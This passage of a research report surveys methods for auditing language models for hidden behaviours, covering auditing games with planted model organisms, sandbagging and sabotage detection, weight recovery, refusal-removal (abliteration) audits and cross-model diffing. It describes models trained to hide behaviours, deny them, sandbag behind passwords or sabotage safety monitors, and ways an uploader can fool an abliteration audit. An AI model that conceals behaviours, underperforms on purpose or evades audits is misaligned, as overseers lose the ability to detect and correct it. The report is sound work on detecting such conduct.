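An auditor who has no earlier checkpoint can't check what training changed, and has to recognise a problem in the final model itself, often without knowing what kind of problem to look for. Researchers measure how well such searches work with auditing games, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group, or an AI agent, tries to find it.

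### Searching for an unknown behaviour

The early games used too few models to show which tools help in general. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 model organisms from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattering the user, appear in ordinary conversation. Others appear only in particular situations, such as when a model shows a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions or gives uniformly positive feedback to users who work at Anthropic.

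The researchers implanted each behaviour in two ways. In transcript distillation, the model trained on 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it trained on 40,000 invented documents about tests in which an AI model showed the behaviour. Many of the resulting models admitted to the behaviour when asked, so the researchers trained them not to confess. They collected sample confessions from a helpful-only Claude model instructed to act out each behaviour. With SFT, the models imitated versions of these answers rewritten to leave the confession out. Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from both good and bad examples, also penalised the original confessions, and the KTO models confessed less often than the SFT models.

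The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model. It investigated until it had written 25,000 tokens, then submitted ten guesses. A run succeeded if any guess matched the hidden behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran the agent 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, or 896 runs per set.

With plain chat, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Three simple black-box tricks made no difference when the agent had to use them by hand (34.5% to 35.0%):

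- Prefilling: the auditor writes the start of the model's answer and the model continues it.
- User persona sampling: the model writes the user's next message instead of the assistant's.
- Text completion: the model continues a piece of raw text, with no chat template.

The same techniques became the three best tools when a second language model wrote 20 or 100 varied inputs at a time and gave the agent all the results. Text completion then reached 58.0%, user persona sampling 53.2% and prefilling 51.6%.

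Whether the five white-box tools helped depended on how the researchers had trained the organism. Two of the tools steered the model's activations towards honesty or confession. The others were a sparse autoencoder, a "logit lens" that reads the model's provisional next-token prediction at an intermediate layer, and an "activation oracle", a language model that describes activations in words.

| Behaviour implanted with | Confessions suppressed with | White-box tools, on average | Text completion with many inputs |
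|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | SFT | 46.9%, against 40.2% for plain chat | 86.6% |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points below plain chat | 82.6% |
| Conversations | SFT | About the same as plain chat | A modest gain |
| Conversations | KTO | 3.8 points below plain chat | At most 2.1 points above plain chat |

A model that learned its behaviour from documents probably writes similar documents when it continues raw text, which would explain the high figures in the last column. No tool helped much with the organisms in the bottom row, where the agent's average success rate across all tools was 22.2%. Nobody knows which row is most like a frontier model with a real problem, so the overall figure of 58.0% can't be used to estimate how often an audit of such a model would succeed. The agent was also far weaker than the models available in late 2026, and a stronger agent might make better use of the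 same tools.

None of the 13 configurations let the agent query the original Llama model or compare the organism with it. The closest thing was the sparse autoencoder, whose features Goodfire had built for the original Llama. *AuditBench* therefore measures what an auditor can find in the final model alone, but not how much access to the original would add. Its success rates aren't directly comparable to the 91% that Minder and colleagues' agent achieved with both models, because the organisms and the grading were different.

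### From evidence to a correct answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked how often each tool's output contained good evidence of the hidden behaviour. They found that the agent often did not benefit from this evidence. They call this the tool-to-agent gap and trace it to three causes.

One problem is that agents neglect useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where the agent could use text completion by hand, it never did. When agents could prefill the model's response, they often wrote an opening that the model would probably have produced anyway. Automatically generating many inputs solved much of this problem.

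Noisy tools also distract the agent from better work. Steering towards honesty made models admit to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued these false leads, succeeding in only 22.3% of runs. Something similar happened with summaries from Petri, an automated tester that holds many trial conversations with a model. With these summaries, the agent found excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 runs, up from 17 with plain chat. But it found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 runs, down from 60, because it relied on the summaries and questioned the model about a third as often.

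Finally, checking a hypothesis against evidence is easier than coming up with the right one. One organism cheated on impossible programming tasks by writing code that returned the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, which were relevant clues, but the agents kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. The features were more useful for a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, where they led the agent to ask about AI policy and raised its successes from 1 in 16 runs to 8. Two black-box tools did better, with 15 successes each.

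The researchers also found a defect that nobody had planted. In 20.3% of the transcripts sampled from an early version of the benchmark, almost all of them from KTO models, the model finished its answer and then invented the user's reply. An auditor with only the final model could have seen this, but the researchers had to look at the training data to explain it. On average, 11.2% of the KTO pairs had a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the models and reran every experiment. The success rates above come from the rerun.

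### What weights and training data add

*AuditBench* grew out of a game that Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). During RL, developers often use a reward model, a second network that scores answers roughly as human raters would. Marks and colleagues trained a language model to aim for whatever such reward models score highly, including bad answers that the reward models overrate, and to conceal this aim. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for. The three teams that had the weights and training data found the hidden objective. The fourth team could only query the model and did not find it.

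The three successful teams had both the model's weights and its training data, so the game doesn't show how much each contributed, although the result is often taken as evidence for white-box access. Only one team worked with black-box access, so its failure might also reflect its skill or luck. No team had the weights without the training data, which is the usual position of someone who downloads an open-weight model.

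In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported repeating the game with AI agents, which, unlike people, can start again without remembering the answer. A single agent found the objective in 13% of runs. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%. Interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data were both key to the successes. The researchers had used this game while developing the agents, so the rates may be higher than they would be on an unfamiliar model.

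An auditor can learn more from a model's fine-tuning data than from questioning the model. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025) asked an agent to tell malicious fine-tunes of OpenAI's models from benign ones. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the agent scored 0.849 when it could read only the fine-tuning data and 0.563 when it could only question the fine-tuned model and its starting model. Several of the malicious models gave harmful answers only when a prompt used a particular cipher or trigger, which the agent could learn from the data but was unlikely to guess.

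Egler and colleagues also point out that the teams in the hidden-objective game knew that the model was misaligned. A real auditor doesn't know whether there is anything to find and could wrongly flag a harmless model, a mistake the teams could not make. *AuditBench* has the same limitation, since all 56 models have a hidden behaviour and the agent isn't penalised for making nine wrong guesses.

### False alarms

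In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or disabling safety monitors, and added two benign versions. They used Petri to test all five with the settings of a real pre-release audit, and a researcher who regularly takes part in such audits had two hours to judge the results. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each benign model.

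Without the human researcher, the automated audit identified only one of the three saboteurs. Petri had marked individual transcripts from the other two as sabotage, but the summary and averages obscured this evidence because all five models misbehaved in many minor ways. The researcher found the evidence by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. These saboteurs were easy to catch because they hadn't been trained to hide, and one wrote in its reasoning that it had a hidden goal of sabotage.

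Treutlein and colleagues warn that the scores mean little on their own because they depend on which prompts the tester uses. An auditor needs another model's scores for comparison, and the choice of comparison model affects the result. Even the two benign models looked unusually misaligned compared with the released Sonnet 4.5.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a harder game about sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. A model that sandbags on tests of dangerous abilities could reach the public with too few safeguards. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), a red team prepared five models and a blue team tried to identify which ones were sandbagging.

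Two of the five models sandbagged unless the prompt contained a "password". Cedar, a version of Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, imitated the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B on many tasks unless a string of special tokens came first. Oak, made from the same model, underperformed only on hacking exercises. Its password was two-space indentation, instead of the usual four, in the list of available tools. With the passwords, the red team could prove that the models still had the abilities.

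The other three models were harmless, but the red team had made some of them look suspicious. Baobab overused double negatives, and Maple sometimes switched languages while reasoning. Yew was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B with extra layers that did nothing, so it looked like a large model that performed strangely poorly.

The blue team had the weights of all five models and a trusted copy of Llama 3.1 8B for comparison. The rules barred it from identifying the red team's starting models, because it could then have compared the five models' scores with the originals'. The rules also barred training at first, and after 160 person-hours the team had classified one of the five models correctly. It suspected all three harmless models and concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was a sandbagger. The team was then allowed to train the models, and after another 80 person-hours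 it caught Cedar and cleared Maple. But it also became less suspicious of Oak, the other sandbagger, so it ended with two correct out of five. The team probably exaggerated its stated confidence, since to win it had to give every sandbagger at least a 90% probability of sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues later analysed each method with the answers known.

| Method | Cedar | Oak | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
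| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Repeated failed tool calls | Frequent, including Yew |
| Trying different prompts | Less improvement than some harmless models | 8 points better at hacking | Harmless models often improved as much |
| Probes for deception | High scores on many tests | No useful signal | Double negatives set them off |
| Training on one correct solution | Full ability restored | 35 points better at hacking | Baobab improved by 10 points on science questions |
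| Training not to refuse | No improvement | No improvement | None |

The blue team had trained the deception probe while the model played an honest or a dishonest character. The probe was the best method in the first phase and correctly pointed to Cedar, but the team gave it little weight because they had no convincing way to check that it was detecting deception. This is a serious problem for auditors who have the weights, because they can't rely on a correct signal if they can't tell it from a false one.

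Asking a model directly is even less reliable. *Did you lie?* (2026) asked 11 yes-or-no questions about sandbagging to ordinary models and to known sandbaggers, including Cedar and Oak. The ordinary Llama 3.3 70B Instruct falsely answered yes to three, including one about underperforming on hacking exercises when it has tools, which is what Oak does. Llama 3.1 8B falsely answered yes to six, while three other ordinary models made no such mistakes. The false alarm rate therefore varies greatly between models, and an auditor can't know it for a model that may be sandbagging.

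### Fine-tuning as a test of hidden capability

Training on a single correct solution was the only method that brought out the hidden abilities of both sandbagging models. For each test, the blue team took one transcript of a stronger Claude model solving a task, trained the suspect model on it repeatedly, and measured the suspect model's score on the whole test. The method needs no earlier checkpoint, so it can be used on any model whose weights the auditor holds or whose developer offers fine-tuning through an interface.

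The logic is that of a lower bound. Let *C* be the best score that anyone could get from the model by training it on at most *k* examples. Every attempt within this limit is one of the possibilities that *C* covers, so, apart from sampling error,

score after any one attempt ≤ *C*

If the model scores 20% before training and 60% after, *C* is at least 60%, regardless of what the developer did to the model earlier or how it behaves in ordinary tests. For a model with public weights, *C* is close to what a safety assessment needs, because malicious users can train the model too. OpenAI followed this reasoning when it adversarially fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b before releasing the weights.

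Taylor and colleagues kept the version from the point in training where the test score had improved most, so some of the improvement may have been luck. To avoid this, the auditor should fix the method in advance or measure the final score on fresh questions.

If a model's score jumps on new chemistry questions after it sees one worked solution, it must already have had most of the knowledge, since one solution can't teach much chemistry. But improvement alone doesn't show that a model already had an ability, because the example may contain the answer. For example, almost all the models became nearly perfect at noughts and crosses after one demonstration, because the computer opponent always played the same way and the models could win by repeating the moves.

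Oak's password raised its hacking score by 13 points, but training raised it by 35. At least 22 of those points therefore came from something other than removing the sandbagging, such as practice with the format of the task. If the blue team had attributed the whole improvement to sandbagging, its estimate of the sandbagging would have been nearly three times too high. The improvement also doesn't show that a model was underperforming on purpose, because an honest model that is unused to a task can improve in the same way. Taylor and colleagues conclude that sandbagging is easier to remove than to detect, and they recommend that developers train models on the relevant tasks before testing them for dangerous abilities.

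Access to the starting model, the original Llama 3.3 70B, would have helped an auditor detect the sandbagging, since Cedar scored far below it on many tests. This comparison works because the red team added the sandbagging last. It could be less informative if a model learned to sandbag during a developer's own training, because an intermediate checkpoint might already sandbag and a pretrained base might score poorly for other reasons.

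#### Why a failed attempt proves little

A low score after training shows only that this attempt didn't reach *C*, which might be much higher. When the blue team trained the models on other kinds of task, Cedar's hacking improved by as much as 17 points, but Oak's didn't improve because Oak sandbagged only on hacking. Training the models not to refuse harmful requests brought out neither model's hacking ability, although it had worked on sandbagging models in earlier studies. If the blue team had tried only these methods on Oak, it would have found no sign of an ability that one relevant example brings out.

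For some tasks, such as open-ended research, nobody can write a correct example. An auditor could instead use RL to reward good answers, but RL can only strengthen answers that the model sometimes gives. If the model underperforms consistently enough, there are no good answers to reward. A model could also perform well whenever it recognises training and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

Password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for their own reasons. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) show in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that a model can keep an ability and still withhold it despite prompting and some kinds of fine-tuning.

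Newer methods try to unlock abilities by changing the model's activations instead of training it. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) does this with about 40 pairs of runs, in which the same model answers once honestly and once while sandbagging. The method needs no second model, but it requires a way to make the model answer honestly, and an auditor who could do that reliably would have little need for the method. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) addresses this by using a prefilled answer in place of an honest one. Prefilling restores part of the suppressed ability, which gives the auditor a first clue to which components suppress the rest.

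#### Testing for a suspected behaviour

Fine-tuning can also help test whether a model has a particular unwanted behaviour. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) train a model on blatant examples of a suspected behaviour, but let training change only a small random share of the weights it would normally adjust. A model that already shows the behaviour in some hidden context should need less change to show it everywhere. They divide the strength of the behaviour after this limited training by its strength after unlimited training. A ratio near 1 means that the limit hardly mattered.

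Some of Kane and colleagues' tests compared the suspect with a control model. For seven organisms from the smaller Qwen version of *AuditBench*, the control was Qwen3-14B, the model the organisms started from, so an auditor without it could not run that test. Other tests used control behaviours instead of a control model. Earlier researchers had searched a large set of prompts and found that the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes pretends to have run code, but they found no prompts that made it lash out at users or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues let training change 5% of the adjustable weights, the ratio was 0.64 for pretending to have run code and 0.00 for the other two behaviours. This is encouraging because nobody had planted the false claims about running code, and the auditor needed neither an earlier checkpoint nor a prompt that triggers them.

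The auditor still has to suspect the right behaviour and choose what share of the weights to train. If the share is too small, the model learns nothing, and if it is too large, the model learns every behaviour equally well. In most experiments, the best share was between about 3% and 25%. Some behaviours are also harder to learn than others for reasons unrelated to any hidden habit. At 5%, an organism made to leave long tasks unfinished struggled to relearn that behaviour, and the other organisms struggled to learn it too. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared their method with other tools in a realistic audit, where nobody tells the auditor which behaviours to try.

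## Can another model stand in for the missing checkpoint?

An auditor who can't obtain the earlier checkpoint may still be able to compare the final model with a substitute. Researchers have tried a version of the final model retrained to write like a base model, a reconstruction from other fine-tunes, a published relative, the final model itself under different instructions, and a model from another developer. What the comparison can show depends on what the substitute shares with the missing checkpoint. For example, a model that writes like the base may be useless for comparing weights.

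### Retraining the final model to write like a base

OpenAI released gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of its two open models, in August 2025 without the base checkpoint. Less than two weeks later, Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, published a retrained version called gpt-oss-20b-base. According to VentureBeat (2025), Morris had first tried and failed to bring out the base model's behaviour with prompts. He then reasoned, in line with the superficial alignment hypothesis, that most of the pretrained knowledge was probably still in the weights, so a tiny update might be enough to make the model write like a base model again.

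For the update he used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a cheap and very common form of fine-tuning. LoRA freezes a weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to the original:

W′ = W + BA

A 4,096-by-4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million entries. At a rank of 16, *B* has 16 columns and *A* has 16 rows, so together they have only about 131,000 entries. After training, the developer can merge the product *BA* (the adapter) into *W*, and the result looks like any other set of weights.

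Morris, who published *gpt-oss-20b-base* under the username jxm, explains in its model card that he adapted one block in each of three layers. This came to about 60 million trainable parameters, or 0.3% of the model's 21 billion. He trained them for four days on roughly 20,000 documents from FineWeb, a public collection of web text, with no chat template. Given the prompt "What is the capital of France?", the retrained model continues with more quiz questions, as a web page might, instead of answering. It also gives instructions that gpt-oss-20b would refuse to give, such as how to build a weapon.

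*Representational Inertia* (2026) may explain why such a small update has such a large effect. In its experiments, replacing a fine-tuned model's activations at an intermediate layer with those of the model it was trained from could reverse the trained behaviour, even though the remaining fine-tuned layers still produced the answer. Those layers could evidently still work with the old representations. An adapter in a few layers might therefore restore much of the old behaviour by moving the activations part of the way back, though this is only a conjecture about Morris's adapter.

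#### Why the original weights are still missing

Morris trained the model to predict web text, which countless settings of the weights can do about equally well. He claims to have recovered, "with some error", only the base model's distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to possible continuations. To recover the weights, the adapter would have to reverse every change OpenAI made in post-training. But it leaves most of the model unchanged and can adjust at most 16 directions in each matrix it modifies.

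An auditor who used the retrained model to compare weights would therefore learn nothing about OpenAI's post-training. Subtracting it from gpt-oss-20b gives

W − (W + BA) = −BA

which contains only Morris's four days of training. Comparing token probabilities makes more sense, because the retrained model does write differently. Even then, the auditor can't separate the effects of OpenAI's post-training from those of FineWeb. The real base learned from OpenAI's own mix of data, so a word that the retrained model favours may simply be common in FineWeb.

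The size of the error is also unknown, because nobody outside OpenAI can compare the retrained model with the real base. Researchers could estimate it by retraining a chat model whose base is public and measuring how close the result comes to that base. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned to try Qwen's instruction-tuned models next, but his stated purpose was to compare how well the extraction works on models without reasoning training.

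Longer retraining might bring the model's outputs closer to those of a base model, but the more an auditor trains the model, the less its behaviour shows about what the weights held before retraining. Kane and colleagues ran into the same problem when they let training change too large a share of the weights.

The retrained model still has some of the chat model's habits. If a prompt labels its lines "Human" and "Assistant", the model sometimes behaves like a polite chatbot, and with the original chat template it can still reason through problems, though somewhat less well. These habits look like remnants of post-training, but Olmo 3 Base's midtraining included instruction data, which suggests that the real base might have some of them too. An auditor would need OpenAI's base checkpoint to find out.

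#### What it revealed about memorised books

The retrained model is better evidence of what the final weights contain. In short tests, it reproduced passages word for word from three of the six copyrighted books Morris tried. A small update trained on 20,000 web documents is very unlikely to have taught it those passages, so gpt-oss-20b had almost certainly memorised them already. As in the sandbagging tests, a failure proves little, because the other three books may also be in the weights in a form this retraining didn't bring out.

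The model card has an example of partial recall. Given the first line of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky", the retrained model continued correctly almost to the end of the verse, then produced nonsense words that are not in the poem.

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* provides much stronger evidence that fine-tuning can bring out memorised books. The researchers fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro to write whole passages from plot summaries alone. The models then reproduced up to 85–90% of copyrighted books that were not in the fine-tuning data, including single passages of more than 460 words. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone brought out books by more than 30 unrelated authors. Training on synthetic text brought out almost nothing, so practice at the task wasn't enough. An auditor who fails to extract memorised text may therefore just have chosen the wrong training text.

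None of these experiments needed the base checkpoint, because they tested what the final weights contain. They can't show how much of each book the base model had memorised, or whether post-training weakened its recall.

### Recovering the original weights from several fine-tunes

Under some conditions, an auditor can recover the exact weights of a missing checkpoint. Horwitz, Kahana and Hoshen did this in *Recovering the Pre-Fine-Tuning Weights of Generative Models* (2024) for models fine-tuned with LoRA from the same starting model.

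A single fine-tune isn't enough, because *W* + *BA* can be split into an original and an adapter in endless ways. Several fine-tunes of the same starting model share the same *W* but have different adapters. Each adapter changes how a matrix responds to only a few directions of input, and different adapters usually affect different directions. Roughly speaking, the original is what most of the models agree on. Horwitz and colleagues find it one matrix at a time:

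1. Average the matrix over all the fine-tuned models, as a first guess at the original.
2. Subtract the guess from each model's matrix. Apply singular value decomposition to the result and keep only the strongest pieces, as many as the adapter's rank. This is an estimate of that model's adapter.
3. Subtract each estimated adapter from its model's matrix, and average the results to get a better guess.
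4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the guess stops improving.

The method starts below the full rank and raises the rank whenever progress stalls, which makes it faster and more accurate. It works without training data and without running the model.

For the language model Mistral 7B, recovering the weights from before fine-tuning required 12 versions fine-tuned on example conversations, or eight fine-tuned on preferences. The mean squared error in the weights was about eight orders of magnitude smaller than for a typical fine-tune when using the conversation versions, and about 12 orders smaller when using the preference versions. The recovered models gave answers very close to the originals'. For the image generator Stable Diffusion, five fine-tunes from a public website were enough.

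An auditor could also tell whether the recovery had worked, which isn't possible with Morris's method. In step 4, the auditor can measure how well the guess and the estimated adapters together reproduce the fine-tuned models. This measure had a correlation of 0.994 with the true error in the weights. The auditor doesn't need to know the adapters' ranks in advance and can work them out from the differences between pairs of models. These differences can also identify a model with a different ancestor. When Horwitz and colleagues added a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 to a set descended from version 1.5, the difference between the added model and every other model had full rank, while the others differed from one another by low-rank matrices.

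For this to work, the auditor needs the weights of several models fine-tuned from the same starting model, all with LoRA or an equally restricted method. Full fine-tuning can change every direction in a matrix, and Horwitz and colleagues leave that case open and say it is probably the hardest. In 2024 they knew of no developer that had released several LoRA-aligned versions of a foundation model.

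The method also recovers only the checkpoint that the fine-tunes started from. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, listed 125 fine-tunes of gpt-oss-20b on Morris's model card. Even if all of them used LoRA, the method would recover gpt-oss-20b, which is already public, not the base model that came before it. It would help more if a company released several specialised models, all made with LoRA from the same unreleased in-house checkpoint.

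### Using a published relative as the reference

Auditors more often have a model related to the missing checkpoint, such as an earlier or later version from the same family. *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?* (Hurtado, 2026) tested what happens when an audit uses the wrong related model. The audit looks for abliteration, a popular way to remove refusals from an open model by editing its weights. "Uncensored" copies made this way appear online within days of most major releases.

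Abliteration relies on the finding that a model's activations shift along a particular direction when it is about to refuse. Call this direction *r*, a vector of length 1. The edit removes from each chosen matrix whatever it writes along *r*:

W(edited) = W − r(rᵀW)

The part removed, *r*(*r*ᵀ*W*), is a single direction multiplied by a single row of numbers, so the difference between the original and edited matrices has a rank-one energy of exactly 100%. In Altaf's measurements, the figure for ordinary instruction tuning is only 4.2%.

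Hurtado puts the rank-one energy and a second signal, taken from the activations, on a common scale and adds them. To get the second signal, the auditor runs the model on harmful and harmless prompts, measures the gap between the two groups' activations along the refusal direction, and divides it by the same gap in the reference model. The ratio is near 1 if the refusal mechanism is intact and falls towards 0 when someone removes it.

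The test set had 57 public models with their refusals removed and 37 with harmless changes, such as ordinary fine-tuning or merging with another model. The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.95, meaning that a randomly chosen model from the first group would score higher than a randomly chosen one from the second 95% of the time. The activation signal alone reached 0.84 and the weight signal alone 0.90. At the chosen threshold, the audit caught 53 of the 57 models with refusals removed and wrongly flagged five of the other 37. When Hurtado set the threshold without using the model family under test, the audit caught 90% of the models with refusals removed, with 11% false alarms.

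The signals compensate for each other's weaknesses. Newer tools remove refusals along several directions at once, which the activation signal can miss but the weight signal usually detects. But the weight signal doesn't distinguish edits that remove refusals from edits that add them. When Hurtado trained an abliterated model to refuse again, its rank-one energy was still 1.0. None of the 37 harmless models had strengthened refusals, so the false alarm rate could be higher in practice.

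#### An honest mistake about the reference

Hurtado tested whether a less suitable reference would do by comparing an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the pretrained base instead of the chat model it was made from. The rank-one energy, which is the share of the difference's squared strength in its strongest component, fell from 1.0 to 0.77. That was high enough to detect the edit, which therefore still dominated the difference even though the difference now also included the developer's post-training.

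This is encouraging for auditors who have only a base model, but it is one case, and the edit was unusually simple. Ordinary instruction tuning makes more diffuse changes, which would not stand out in the same way. The activation signal might also weaken more than the weight signal, because a pretrained base has had little or no refusal training and may show a smaller gap between harmful and harmless prompts.

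Hurtado attributes the activation signal's success on new model families to the use of a reference, but the evidence for this is mixed. Hurtado also ran an older scan, by Glen Messenger, with and without a reference. Adding the reference raised the share of altered models caught from 35% to 42%, but it also raised false alarms from 6% to 20%, so it gave little net benefit. Hurtado's activation signal caught 83%, with 27% false alarms, so much of the improvement over the older scan probably came from measuring refusal more directly.

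#### A dishonest choice of reference

An uploader can defeat the audit completely by choosing a misleading reference, which takes no training and almost no skill. The simplest way is to name the altered model as its own reference. The weight difference is then zero, the activation ratio is exactly 1, and the model looks untouched. A less obvious way is to name another copy that has already lost its refusals. Hurtado tried this with two models, and both passed.

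Auditors therefore need attestation, meaning trustworthy evidence that the reference is the checkpoint it is claimed to be. For example, the original publisher can sign a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the weights file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so an auditor can check that a copy of the reference is genuine. Hurtado also mentions hardware that records how a model was trained, and recommends rejecting any reference that the uploader supplies.

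A signed hash shows who published the reference but not whether the audited model was made from it. Comparing the two sets of weights, as Altaf did with OLMo 2, would expose an unrelated model but not an altered sibling, which belongs to the same family and has almost the same weights. Hurtado suggests running the refusal audit on the reference as well, but has not tested this, and that audit would need its own trusted reference.

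With a closed model, usually only the developer under audit can supply the earlier checkpoint. The developer's signature shows that it vouched for the file, which is useful if it later changes its account. But the auditor still has to trust that the developer supplied the right checkpoint, or find evidence from someone else.

Even with attestation, a model's owner who knows how the test works can train the model to pass it while still complying with harmful requests. Hurtado therefore presents the audit as a first filter for a platform that hosts many models, where a flag leads to a manual review. A pass is much weaker evidence if the owner had a reason to cheat.

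### Comparing a model with itself under a safety prompt

An auditor can also avoid needing a related checkpoint by using the final model as its own reference, with different instructions. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tested this on the 56 models of *AuditBench*, each of which has one hidden behaviour and has been trained not to confess it. The study compares a method that needs the starting model with one that can work without it. It calls the starting model a "base", but Sheshadri and colleagues trained the AuditBench models from a finished chat model.

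#### With the starting model

Singular-value truncation is the method that needs the starting model. The auditor subtracts the starting model's weights from the organism's, keeps only the strongest piece of each difference matrix, and adds these pieces back to the starting model. The auditor hopes that the strongest piece carries the hidden behaviour and the weaker pieces carry the later training not to admit it. If so, the truncated model should have the behaviour and admit it.

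The forum post *SVD on weight differences for model auditing* describes a test of the same method with 15 general prompts that invite a confession. GPT-5 read the truncated model's answers and made ten guesses at the hidden behaviour, as in the original benchmark. The success rate was 85–98% for organisms that learned their behaviour from documents, but only 18–38% for those that learned it from conversations.

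In one example, a model organism gave only positive feedback to people who worked at Anthropic. When asked to confess, the full model gave a generic remark about hedging too much. The truncated version replied that it might be too agreeable towards people with certain professional affiliations, and suggested the auditor test this by pretending to be an AI researcher.

These figures may overstate how much having the starting model helped. With text completion, which needs only the final model, Sheshadri and colleagues' agent succeeded in 83–87% of runs on the document-trained organisms. Their agent was also based on a much weaker model than GPT-5, so comparing the two sets of results doesn't show how much of the difference came from truncation.

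Results were probably poor for the conversation-trained organisms because they rarely admitted to their behaviour in the first place. Even before the training not to confess, they admitted to it only 10.5% of the time when asked, compared with 59% for the document-trained ones. Truncation can at best undo the training not to confess, so it can't make a model describe a habit that it never learned to describe.

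The method also depends on these updates being unusually close to rank one. In most of the difference matrices that the post examines, the stable rank (one divided by the rank-one energy) was between 1 and 2, so the strongest piece held at least half of the total energy. All the organisms were made with LoRA, and whether truncation works after full fine-tuning is an open question. Truncation also did badly on the model from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, which has 52 odd habits instead of one. Keeping one piece revealed none of them, while keeping three pieces revealed three habits and led GPT-5 to suspect that the habits had something to do with reward models.

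#### Without the starting model

The other method, adversarial decoding, amplifies differences in token probabilities, much like the amplification methods described earlier. The ICML study calls it black-box, but it is grey-box in this report's terms because the auditor needs those probabilities. It performed as well as truncation, and it also worked when the researchers replaced the starting model with a reference that had a safety prompt.

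The usual amplification formula, which Brzozowski and colleagues also use, shows what such a comparison can find. With the same model on both sides, a token's score is

(1 + β) × log p(token, ordinary prompt) − β × log p(token, safety prompt)

where β sets the strength of the amplification. Suppose that β is 1 and a revealing token has a probability of 1% under the ordinary prompt and 0.1% under the safety prompt. Its new weight is 0.01² / 0.001 = 0.1, ten times its original probability (before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1). If the token has a probability of 1% under both prompts, its weight stays at 0.01, and the method does nothing to bring it out.

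The comparison can therefore reveal what a model does differently when told to be safe, but not what training changed. It may clearly show a behaviour that the model has learned to treat as risky, but it will miss a bias introduced by training if the model shows that bias equally under both prompts. A comparison with the starting model would reveal the bias, because the starting model would lack it under either prompt.

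An auditor who uses the method should also vary the wording of the safety prompt. Different wordings set different boundaries between safe and unsafe behaviour, so a finding that appears with only one wording may reflect the prompt more than the model. The successful tests used model organisms with a planted behaviour, so they don't show how often the method would raise a false alarm on a model with no hidden behaviour.

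### Comparing models from different developers

If no relative is available, an auditor can compare the model with one from another developer. The auditor can't subtract one model's weights from the other's, because the models may have different numbers of layers, different matrix sizes and different ways of splitting text into tokens. A crosscoder can still compare their activations, but the ordinary version tends to find features that the models share, because a shared feature helps to reconstruct the activations of both. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) introduces the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, which is designed to look for differences instead.

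This crosscoder divides its dictionary into three parts: features for model A alone, features for model B alone, and shared features. It can reconstruct model A's activations using only A's features and the shared ones, and model B's using only B's features and the shared ones. A concept that only model A represents can then go into A's part without having to fit model B as well. In tests on artificial data where the true differences were known, this version found more of them than an ordinary crosscoder did, but it generally also reported more false ones.

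Jiralerspong and Bricken trained it on activations from the middle layers of two pairs of models, using 100 million matching pairs of tokens from web text and chat. They searched the resulting features for ones that might be of concern, then strengthened or weakened each candidate while the model was writing. In the comparison of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3-8B, they found:

- A Qwen feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. Strengthening it produced pro-government propaganda. Weakening it led the model to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do.
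- A Llama feature for American exceptionalism. Strengthening it turned balanced answers into claims of American superiority, but weakening it had no clear effect.

The other pair was gpt-oss-20b and DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B. The DeepSeek model had a Communist Party feature much like Qwen's. In gpt-oss-20b, the researchers found a feature for refusing to reproduce copyrighted material. When they strengthened it, the model refused, on copyright grounds, even to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich. When they weakened it, the model tried to supply the requested text but mostly made it up. Morris's retrained version of the same model had recited passages from three books, so switching off a refusal does not necessarily bring out everything a model has memorised.

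The copyright feature is the best evidence that the method can find unexpected differences. The researchers had suspected the political differences from earlier work, but they didn't know beforehand that the two models differed on copyright.

Five training runs of the crosscoder on the Llama and Qwen pair tested how reliably the features recur. The runs differed in the share of the dictionary set aside for exclusive features and, at the largest share, in the random starting point.

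| Feature | Shares of 1% and 3%, one run each | Share of 5%, three runs | All five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
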